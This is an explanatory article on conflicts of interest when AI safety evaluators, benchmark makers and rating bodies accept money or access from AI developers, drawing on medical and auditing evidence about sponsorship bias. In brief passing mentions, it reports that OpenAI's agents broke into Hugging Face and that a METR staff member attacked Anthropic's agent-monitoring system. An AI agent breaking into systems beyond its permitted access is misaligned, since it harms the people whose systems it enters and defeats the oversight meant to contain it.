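# Research integrity in AI safety organisations that take money from AI developers

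## What it means for a safety organisation to take a developer's money

AI safety organisations are bodies outside the leading AI companies whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They test models, build benchmarks, publish research and rate companies on their safety practices. The companies they study, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Many safety organisations also accept fees, grants or free use of models from developers, or donations from developers' employees. Their findings can then help or hurt the people who fund them. Medicine and accounting have had the same problem for much longer, because drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs and companies pay the auditors who check their books. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this problem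 comes from those two fields.

### Kinds of organisation

Evaluators test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It publishes its assessments for the public, governments and companies, and many developers have adopted safety policies that build on an approach it prototyped. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by models, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the field's dedicated workforce at the start of 2026 was only a few hundred full-time people, including those at government institutes.

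Some evaluators now work inside the developer, with access like an employee's. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Benchmark makers write the standard tests people use to compare models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into an index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* credits the index with helping to spot a possible acceleration in AI progress around April 2024. OpenAI also commissioned Epoch AI to build the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Investment firms and government departments hire Epoch AI as a consultant, so its numbers inform investment and policy decisions.

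Research nonprofits produce methods, papers and policy proposals, and they train people. Redwood Research worked with METR in the summer of 2026 to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. MATS trains new safety researchers, some of whom later work at developers.

Rating bodies grade the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, from Anthropic and OpenAI to DeepSeek and Mistral, across six areas of safety practice. An outside panel of experts scores them, and the institute publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on the companies. Raters work mostly from public documents, so they need little from the companies they grade, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

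These categories overlap, since Epoch AI also evaluates models and METR also publishes basic research. Readers of any of these organisations' work can seldom repeat it. A legislator cannot rerun a test on a model that no longer exists in the tested form, or interview the staff whom an evaluator interviewed. For this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names independence as one of the distinctive strengths of outside assessment, and argues that assessment is more trustworthy when assessors have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. The same report acknowledges that outside evaluators need developers' permission and access to their models. Most of the difficulties with developers' money arise from this conflict between the need for independence and the reliance on developers for access.

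### Forms of support

Support from a developer, or from people close to one, comes in seven main forms.

- Unrestricted grant: money for general running costs, with no particular product attached. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page lists one of $22.7 million in October 2026, though it came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and not from a developer.
- Commissioned work: the developer orders a product, such as a benchmark, a dataset or a report.
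- Fee for an evaluation: the developer pays outsiders to test its model. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate, as it explains in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).
- In-kind support: free model use, computing credits or special access. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page records ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI, with an estimated value of $120,000, in March 2026.
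- Investment in the organisation: someone buys a share of it and expects a return. Apollo Research (2026) raised a first round of investment when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. None of the investors it named is a developer.
- Gifts from a developer's employees: the donors act as private individuals, but their wealth often consists of the developer's shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how large this source could become.
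- Grants from linked foundations or investors: the giver is legally separate from the developer but holds a stake in it. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025.

The form of support matters because each form gives the developer a different kind of influence over the recipient. A developer that commissions work can shape the product. An unrestricted grant gives it no say over any particular report, but the recipient may still hope for a renewal. Support in kind is easy to overlook when accounts include only cash. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens", tokens being the units in which developers measure the use of their models. An organisation can also have a financial interest in developers' success without receiving anything from them. Epoch AI, for example, keeps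 part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks.

### Conflict of interest

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest in medicine as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. Later policies have drawn on this definition. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes it with a patient's welfare and the validity of research as examples of primary interests, and financial gain as an example of a secondary one.

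*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report by a US Institute of Medicine committee, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on judgement or actions. The conflict exists whether or not the influence ever occurs.

An evaluator's primary interest is an accurate finding about a model. Its secondary interests might include next year's income, early access to the next model, or the good opinion of friends who work at the developer. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and a nonprofit has to attend to its income to stay open. They become objectionable when someone making a professional decision gives them more weight than the primary interest. Conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and compare than ambition or friendship, although the committee did not think it more corrupting.

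Having a conflict of interest is therefore not misconduct. Saying that an evaluator has one describes its situation and implies nothing about the honesty of its staff. If a payment does distort a finding, that is a separate wrong, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback, and it calls for different procedures.

The National Academies committee responded to two suggestions that people with conflicts of interest often make, that critics should look at their record or at the work itself. Outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Many of the people who depend on a finding cannot judge its validity, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side, so a reader has little to go on except whether the researcher was free to choose the less welcome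 answer. These problems apply with some force to AI evaluation, where a tester must decide how hard to push a model before concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could result. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer or closer, or the decision-maker has more discretion. The seriousness of the harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, the number of people a bad decision would affect, and how accountable the decision-maker is. A fee that covers a third of an evaluator's budget creates a much more severe conflict than a few free subscriptions for trainees. The value of a gift is an imperfect guide to severity, though, because research cited by the committee suggests that even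 small gifts can influence people without their noticing.

AI evaluation is vulnerable by these criteria. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors use different threat models and scoring methods, often leave their pass/fail criteria implicit, and usually work under confidential contracts. Assessors therefore have wide discretion and weak accountability, and their findings may concern products with hundreds of millions of users.

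An evaluator who discovers that a model can help with a biological weapon has a duty to report the finding and a duty not to spread the recipe. Because both duties are primary, the committee calls this a conflict of obligation, and cutting the recipe from the report is not a sign of a developer's influence. Convictions, like money, can also bias an evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts to financial ones and treats them as harder to identify and contain. Refusing developers' money therefore removes only one conflict. An organisation that depends on donations from people who fear AI, for example, may have its own reasons to prefer an alarming result.

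### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor's judgement is free of influences that would compromise it. TXCPA (2026), the Texas society of accountants, describes independence in appearance as avoiding situations that a reasonable third party who knows all the relevant facts would see as impairing the auditor's objectivity.

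The PCAOB's *AU Section 220* (1972), an American auditing standard since superseded, gives the classic example of an auditor who is also a director of the company he audits. He might be honest, but the public would be unlikely to accept him as independent, because he would in effect be auditing decisions he had helped to make. The standard treats an auditor with a large financial interest in the client the same way.

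Readers have to judge an auditor's independence by appearance because they can't know what the auditor is thinking. The Journal of Accountancy calls appearance a "surrogate" for independence in fact, and an imperfect one, since the public may doubt a firm that is actually independent. Conversely, an evaluator that takes no money may look independent and still soften a report for fear of losing access to the developer's next model.

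Medicine and auditing seem to disagree about appearances. The National Academies committee objected to rules that separate "actual" from "perceived" conflicts, because such rules suggest that a conflict isn't real until someone gives in to it, and they expose proper conduct to the suspicions of people who know little about it. Auditors address much of the second worry by specifying whose perception counts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets *Independence* rules for government audits, which rely on the view of a hypothetical person with the relevant skills and experience who weighs all the facts the auditor knows or should know, including any safeguards. Under this test, an angry post online does not show that an evaluator lacks independence in appearance. Heavy reliance on one developer's fees might, because the GAO lists undue dependence on income from a single audited body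 among its threats to independence. It also requires auditors to weigh threats together, since several small ones can add up.

### Why organisations seek the money and why developers give it

The most obvious reason to take a developer's money is to pay staff. Safety organisations recruit researchers and engineers who could earn far more at a developer than most nonprofits can offer. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal for donations by a nonprofit evaluator, lists attracting senior technical staff as one use of the money. Transluce already earns about 20% of its funding and hopes to build that income into a sustainable business. Apollo Research gave a related reason for becoming a company: demand for its evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale.

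Computing is also expensive. Testing an agent on long tasks means running it many times. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialised tools that developers have. Free credits from the developer make up part of the difference.

Donors can in principle meet both of those costs. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026. But no donor can supply an unreleased model, a version of it without the usual safeguards, or the logs of a developer's internal agents. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues count this among the investigation's important limits. A developer can give access without paying, as METR's case shows,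 but that access still gives it leverage over organisations that decline its money.

Developers have their own reasons to pay for outside scrutiny or allow it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out how each company will manage severe risks, all provide for external evaluation, though with qualifiers such as "as appropriate". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Such laws will probably make fees more common, because a developer that must hire an auditor will usually pay it.

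Outside testers also find faults, and a developer would rather learn of a gap in its monitoring from METR than from an incident. Commissioned benchmarks help it measure its own progress. A favourable outside report may reassure customers, insurers and governments in a way that the company's own word cannot. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described such evaluators as key to verifying that companies follow their stated safety practices.

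A developer can have any of these motives without wanting to buy a good result, but the arrangement still gives it influence. Developers largely choose whether to take part in assessments, and they can affect the timing, scope and publication of those that draw on private information. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardise their future access.

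### Three duties

A safety organisation that accepts such support has duties to its readers, its mission and its contributors. It owes readers accurate findings and enough information about its funding and contracts to decide how far to rely on those findings.

The duty to the mission goes beyond accuracy. An organisation can publish nothing false and still drift towards the questions developers will pay to have answered, or come to depend so heavily on one developer that it cannot afford to refuse a bad contract.

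Contributors are people outside the organisation's staff who supply problems, data, expertise or labour. Some would gladly help a developer improve its models, and others would refuse. They can choose only if the organisation tells them, before they start, who is paying and what the developer may do with their work. Even if a benchmark is sound and its funding is fully disclosed on publication, the people who wrote its questions may have learned about the funder too late to decline.

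## What is known about whether funders change findings

Many academics who study technology companies fail to disclose funding from them. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) guess that these researchers often regard the money as irrelevant to their work. Researchers at AI safety organisations may be equally confident that funding does not affect theirs. The best evidence on whether such confidence is justified comes from medicine, where researchers can compare thousands of company-funded trials with trials funded by others.

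### The evidence from medicine

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviewers found 75 papers that had already compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways, and pooled the figures where the papers reported them in a compatible form. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials compared across the 75 papers at more than 8,000.

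The reviewers give their results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means sponsored studies reported such results 27% more often than other studies. If 50% of the other studies favoured a drug, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
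| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The reviewers graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Safety evaluations are mostly about harms, so the medical evidence most relevant to them is also the weakest.

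Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies used worse methods. The usual checklist covers, for example, whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, whether doctors and patients were kept from knowing who was getting which drug (blinding), and whether the researchers lost track of participants. Sponsored studies did no worse on any item compared, and they did better on blinding. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard assessments of this kind cannot explain. Careful methods are therefore weak evidence that a funder has had no effect.

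Companies may pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, so a gap between sponsored and independent studies doesn't by itself show that funding changed the findings. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes a comparison in which 85% of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, against 50% of government-funded ones. The industry trials tended to come later in a drug's development, when researchers had better reason to think the drug worked.

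Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided much of this problem by finding trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth, for instance, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

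Most of this difference arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, while differences in dose, length and patients explained little of it. The gap was also smaller after medical journals began requiring preregistration (a public record of a trial made before it starts) in 2005. Her result helps explain the Cochrane finding, since a checklist applied to published trials misses the unpublished ones.

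Selective publication may explain only part of the sponsorship bias in drug trials. A study described in ProMarket, an economics publication, found that the bias is larger for drugs with distinctive side effects, which let doctors guess what a patient is taking. Its author infers that sponsorship also influences the physicians who oversee a trial.

The effect varies between fields in both size and direction. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses a study of research on milk, juice and soft drinks. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 others. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts five studies that found an association and six that did not. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical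 Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports the opposite pattern in laboratory research on statins, which lower cholesterol. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if early results are too optimistic. If so, the effect of industry funding depends on what the company needs the finding for.

Some evidence also suggests that trials favour their industry sponsor less often when other funders share the cost. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 409 influential industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with shared funding. Even the lower figure is high, and the comparison does not show that the other funders caused the difference.

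### How influence works without fraud

Funders can influence findings without anyone falsifying data. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that the Cochrane review's authors listed several ways this can happen: the framing of questions, the design and conduct of a study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Researchers who hope for another grant may do some of these things without being asked.

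A funder's choice of question can mislead the public even if every study it pays for is sound. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports on a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these, 40% focused on lack of exercise and 10% on eating highly processed food. Both may contribute to obesity, but the industry sells only the food. An AI developer could likewise fund honest research on how criminals misuse its models while nobody studies the risks of its own business decisions.

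Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a related process called industrial selection. A company chooses from a varied group of scientists, funds those whose views and methods already suit it, and does not interfere with their work. The money helps those scientists publish and win promotion, so their approach spreads through the field even though none of them has changed their mind. A safety organisation cannot rule this out by confirming that its opinions are sincere, because the developer may have picked it for those opinions.

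Lexchin and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, named inappropriate comparison drugs as one explanation for the favourable results in a review of 30 studies. A new drug looks better against a placebo than against its strongest rival. An AI evaluator has similar freedom when measuring how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. It can choose whether to compare the model with a search engine or last year's model, how many attempts to allow, and where to set the threshold for concern.

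Researchers can also choose how strict their statistical standards are. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted a lenient significance threshold when they measured benefits of Facebook to well-being. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, the researchers used stricter corrections when looking for harmful effects. Under those corrections, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant, though it would have passed the conventional test that Meta's researchers had used for benefits to turnout. Stricter corrections can be proper, but here the standard was higher for the less welcome findings.

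The same collaboration shows that a company that controls what researchers are studying can also change it. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and readers of the first papers did not know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their pollution. An evaluator faces a version of this risk whenever a developer chooses which copy of a model to supply.

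Of the ways funders might change findings, selective publication has the strongest evidence, which comes from Oostrom. In medicine, outsiders can at least use trial registries to count the unpublished studies. Most AI evaluations are carried out under confidential contracts, so they can go unpublished without anyone outside knowing they took place.

Many people read only the summary, so its wording matters. In the Cochrane review, conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). A report on a model could describe several alarming test results in its appendix and still open by calling the overall risk low. Each sentence might be defensible, but someone who read only the first page would be reassured.

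Self-censorship leaves the least evidence because it consists of what people decide not to write. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that social media researchers who depend on a platform's official data feed may hold back work based on data gathered in other ways, for fear of losing the feed. Brundage and colleagues have the same worry about AI assessors who depend on access. These are reasonable inferences from incentives, but neither group measured how often self-censorship happens.

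### Studies of technology companies

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known account of technology companies' influence on academics, compares them with tobacco companies. Its history begins in 1954, when evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was reaching the public. American tobacco companies took out full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it could claim to have provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided on the grants and rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The companies' motives became clear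 only in 1998, when litigation forced the release of internal documents.

Abdalla and Abdalla then asked how far large technology companies had a similar presence in universities. They checked the web pages and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award directly from one of these companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. When they added graduate funding and past employment, including internships, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84%). Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received direct funding and 32 (97%) had some financial tie.

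Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties and did not examine whether funded academics reached different conclusions. They also could not determine whether another 118 people had direct funding. If none of them did, the 52% would fall to 29%. Direct funding was just as common among AI researchers in general (48 of 83, or 58%) as among those who wrote on ethics, so the companies may have been paying for AI research generally. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot show intent, because they have no equivalent of the tobacco documents, and that technology has brought benefits that cigarettes have not.

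In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period. Readers could have identified ties from the papers themselves in only 20%. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured by adding up years of funding or collaboration with each company.

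Papers with company ties were over-represented in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on platform dynamics. This fits the idea that companies prefer attention to fall on their users' behaviour, but the researchers cannot tell whether the companies changed anyone's priorities or chose people whose priorities already suited them. They also did not test whether authors with ties reach different findings from authors without them on the same topic. Lundh and colleagues were able to pool studies that made this comparison in medicine.

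Studies of AI research itself mostly measure how involved companies are. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that about 28% of language processing papers over the whole period had an author from industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies may pick the best researchers or give them better computers, so a citation advantage is weak evidence of bias, but it does mean that any bias would reach a larger audience.

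*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which questions researchers study. It compares 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large developers and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias became almost entirely academic. But only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems of deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. Because these shares are so close, company priorities can't be the only reason such papers are rare. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data, because outsiders mostly can't get the information developers have on how people use their products.

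Only one of these projects resembles an experiment on evaluators. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) were concerned about firms that sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models. They simulated two such firms, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each firm wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same small model on each firm's answers. Both firms then judged the two trained models on 805 new queries. The GPT-4o firm preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while the Claude firm preferred that model 39% of the time.

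A judge can favour a client's product in good faith because the product has learned the judge's taste. This result comes from a simulation in which no money changed hands, and language models are known to favour their own style, so the effect may differ in size for human experts. It is most relevant to a safety organisation that helps a developer improve a model and later grades it.

### Whether the medical result carries over

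No published study appears to have tested whether AI safety organisations with developer money report different findings from those without it. Critics have instead described the connections between organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman, who also led the social media study, maps the ties between AI companies, wealthy donors and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He finds that people move freely between companies, charities and evaluators, and that some donors to the charities have also invested in the companies. He argues that the public may reasonably doubt these evaluators' independence. His argument is about whether they appear independent, and he doesn't compare their reports.

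There are good reasons to expect some version of the medical effect. AI evaluators have more discretion than people who run drug trials, and fewer of their unpublished results leave any record. They also have few possible customers. A clinical researcher who offends one drug company can approach others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each controls access to its models even for evaluators who don't take its money. For *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members, who take no money from large technology companies. Of the AI researchers among them, 72% still named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work.

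However, the companies themselves carried out many of the sponsored studies in the Cochrane review. A safety organisation did not build the model it tests and earns nothing from its sales, so the medical ratio may overstate the effect of a fee paid to an outside body. The statin studies suggest that the effect may also depend on how the results will be used. A developer that orders a private test to decide whether a model is safe to release has some reason to want the truth, but less reason to want an unflattering report that its customers will read.

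Staff motives can also make evaluators more or less independent of developers. Many people join safety organisations because they are worried about AI, which may make them harder to sway than a contractor with no view of the product. But a shared mission can also bring them close to the safety teams inside developers, who may be former colleagues with similar beliefs. Evaluators might then give those teams the benefit of the doubt, or test only for the dangers both groups already have in mind.

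The biggest difference from medicine is that it is often unclear which finding a funder would prefer. A drug company wants its drug to work. A report that a model can deceive its users embarrasses the developer, but it may also bring the evaluator press coverage and donations, and it can make the model look capable. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research complains that funders close to Silicon Valley increasingly favour research on distant, existential threats over present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. The coalition has its own interest in making this complaint, because it is raising money for work on present harms. Still, if it is right, an organisation could face pressure from a developer to understate a finding and from donors to overstate it. These pressures might cancel out on average but still distort individual reports.

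Honest researchers with sound methods produced the sponsorship gap in medicine, so a safety organisation can't rely on its own sense of integrity. But the medical evidence isn't strong enough to predict how large the effect would be in AI safety, or always even its direction.

### How someone could test it

Oostrom's method would adapt fairly well. Researchers would collect reports by different evaluators on the same models and ask readers who do not know who paid to score how reassuring each report is. They could then fit a simple equation:

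score = evaluator's usual leniency + model's actual safety + *b* × funding + error

Here "funding" equals one if the model's developer supports the evaluator and zero if it does not. If the sponsorship effect, *b*, is positive, evaluators are more reassuring about their funders' models than the evaluators' own habits and other people's reports on the same models would predict. The method needs evaluators that cover both funders and non-funders, and some already exist. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, comes from research groups at MIT that receive money from some of the companies in the sample. The researchers state that none of those companies influenced the work, and comparing funders with similar non-funders would be one way to check.

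The scorers should grade results and conclusions separately, because the medical evidence suggests that a study's conclusions can differ from its results. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a review of research on artificially sweetened drinks, graded them separately. The review's plan also included repeating the analysis without studies that disclosed no funding, in case industry had secretly paid for some of them. In AI, the researchers would need to repeat the analysis under several definitions of support. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, treats free drugs, equipment and services as financial support, and free model use seems equivalent. Gifts from a developer's employees and investors are harder to classify, and if nearly every evaluator receives some, there may be no group without them for comparison.

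Developers may choose to fund evaluators who already think well of them, and this industrial selection would complicate the result. It would help to compare an evaluator's findings about the same developer before and after payments start or stop. Unpublished reports are a worse problem, and the only real remedy is for evaluators to register each evaluation publicly when it begins, as researchers do for clinical trials.

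The small number of reports also makes any effect of funding hard to detect. Suppose that half of independent reports are reassuring and that developer funding raises the share to about 64%, in line with the effect Cochrane found for efficacy results. A simple comparison would need roughly 200 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing evaluators on the same models would require fewer reports, but a field with a few hundred staff may take years to produce enough comparable ones.

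An experiment could give a partial answer sooner. Researchers could give many experienced evaluators the same test logs, tell a random half that the model's developer is paying for the report, and compare the two groups' written conclusions. Researchers have already run experiments on how auditors are paid. The evaluator study would test whether knowing who the funder is changes how evaluators interpret and describe results. It could not reproduce the fear of losing a real contract, or show which questions an organisation stopped asking years earlier.

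## Deciding whether to accept a developer's money, and in what form

Safety organisations disagree about whether to accept developers' money and in what form, and several have published their rules. One takes nothing from companies, another sells services but refuses gifts, and a third accepts most offers as long as it can disclose them. These differences are partly explained by the work each organisation does, since a policy institute that criticises the industry using public documents can do without many things needed by one that tests unreleased models.

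### Six organisations' rules

The AI Now Institute, which does policy research on the social consequences of AI, has the simplest rule. Since mid-2022 it has taken no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it aims to hold accountable. Foundations fund it instead, generally without tying their money to particular projects.

METR also takes no money from AI companies, although it tests their models before release. In *Why donate?*, METR credits independent donors with keeping its evaluations trustworthy and letting it pursue the research it finds most promising. On its main page, METR says it "has not accepted" money from the companies and "cannot accept" gifts from their employees, so only the second refusal is worded as a rule. METR can afford to refuse both kinds of money, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six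 months.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks for a market rate. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. Apart from fees, it accepts no grants or investment from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Its rules, published in November 2025, describe fees as an interim arrangement until the field matures and other mechanisms look promising.

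FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches how to make AI systems robust and safe, sells consulting to developers. Its *We are committed to transparency* caps this income at 10% of yearly revenue from all for-profit developers combined. FAR.AI charges these companies market rates where practical and may work for governments and nonprofits for free.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows it to accept money from developers, including payment for evaluations, provided that it discloses the funding. By that date, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. In 2025 it received no money from developers themselves, though their employees gave a substantial amount.

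Epoch AI has a long public record of commissions. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks six questions:

- Will the partner make important decisions about AI?
- Will the project deepen Epoch AI's own understanding?
- Will the work be public?
- Will Epoch AI have full editorial independence over anything it publishes?
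- Can it learn from the partner?
- Is the price at least what industry consultants charge?

Epoch AI treats several of these as preferences. It makes exceptions to publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

### The order of the decision

An organisation offered money by a developer has to decide what kind of conflict of interest the money would create, whether any of the terms are unacceptable in themselves, and whether it can manage the remaining conflict. It helps to answer these questions before considering the size of the offer, because a large sum makes them harder to answer honestly.

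The decision starts with a list of what the organisation expects to say that could affect the funder. The list includes findings about the funder's own models and conduct, as well as general claims that affect its business, such as how fast AI is progressing or whether a proposed law is workable. The same grant could create a severe conflict of interest for an organisation that grades developers but a mild one for an organisation that trains students.

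An evaluator could also please its funder by being hard on the funder's rivals, a conflict that is easier to overlook. When Transluce publishes an evaluation of a developer, it therefore discloses money from that developer and from its immediate competitors. An organisation that accepts a grant this year and begins testing the donor's models next year will have the same conflict as one that did both at once, so Apollo Research's rule extends to companies it expects to evaluate.

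The next step is to classify the offer by who is giving, what they get in return and whether they can take the support back. The donor's name does not always show whether the money counts as coming from a developer. Transluce counts the OpenAI Foundation as a developer because its definition includes affiliated bodies governed by largely the same people. FAR.AI does the same for charities that act on a developer's behalf.

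A grant from a fund with several backers is harder to classify. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that developers set up, supports that fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that philanthropists also contribute and that an independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. No single developer picked FAR.AI, then, but some of the money probably came from developers. Readers can't tell from FAR.AI's published rules whether the grant counts towards the 10% cap. When it's unclear, the cautious choice is to count the money as a developer's and explain why.

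An offer letter may also describe the money as a grant even though the developer gets private briefings or an early look at results in return. The organisation should treat such an offer as partly a sale.

Some terms are bad enough that an organisation should refuse them however good the rest of the offer is. The published policies between them rule out:

- pay that depends on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* adds that evaluators should not earn more for finding more failures, either;
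- editorial control for the funder, or a ban on studying some subject;
- any agreement that would limit the organisation's freedom to comment on models already available to the public;
- grants or investment, on top of a fee, from a company under evaluation;
- work that would misrepresent the organisation's research.

An organisation with fixed rules will sometimes turn away harmless money. But staff who have already met a developer's team and planned how to spend its money are badly placed to judge whether their case is an exception. Outsiders can also check whether an organisation followed a fixed rule more easily than whether it kept a promise to use good judgement. Organisations do sometimes apply such rules. FAR.AI, for example, reports that it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish.

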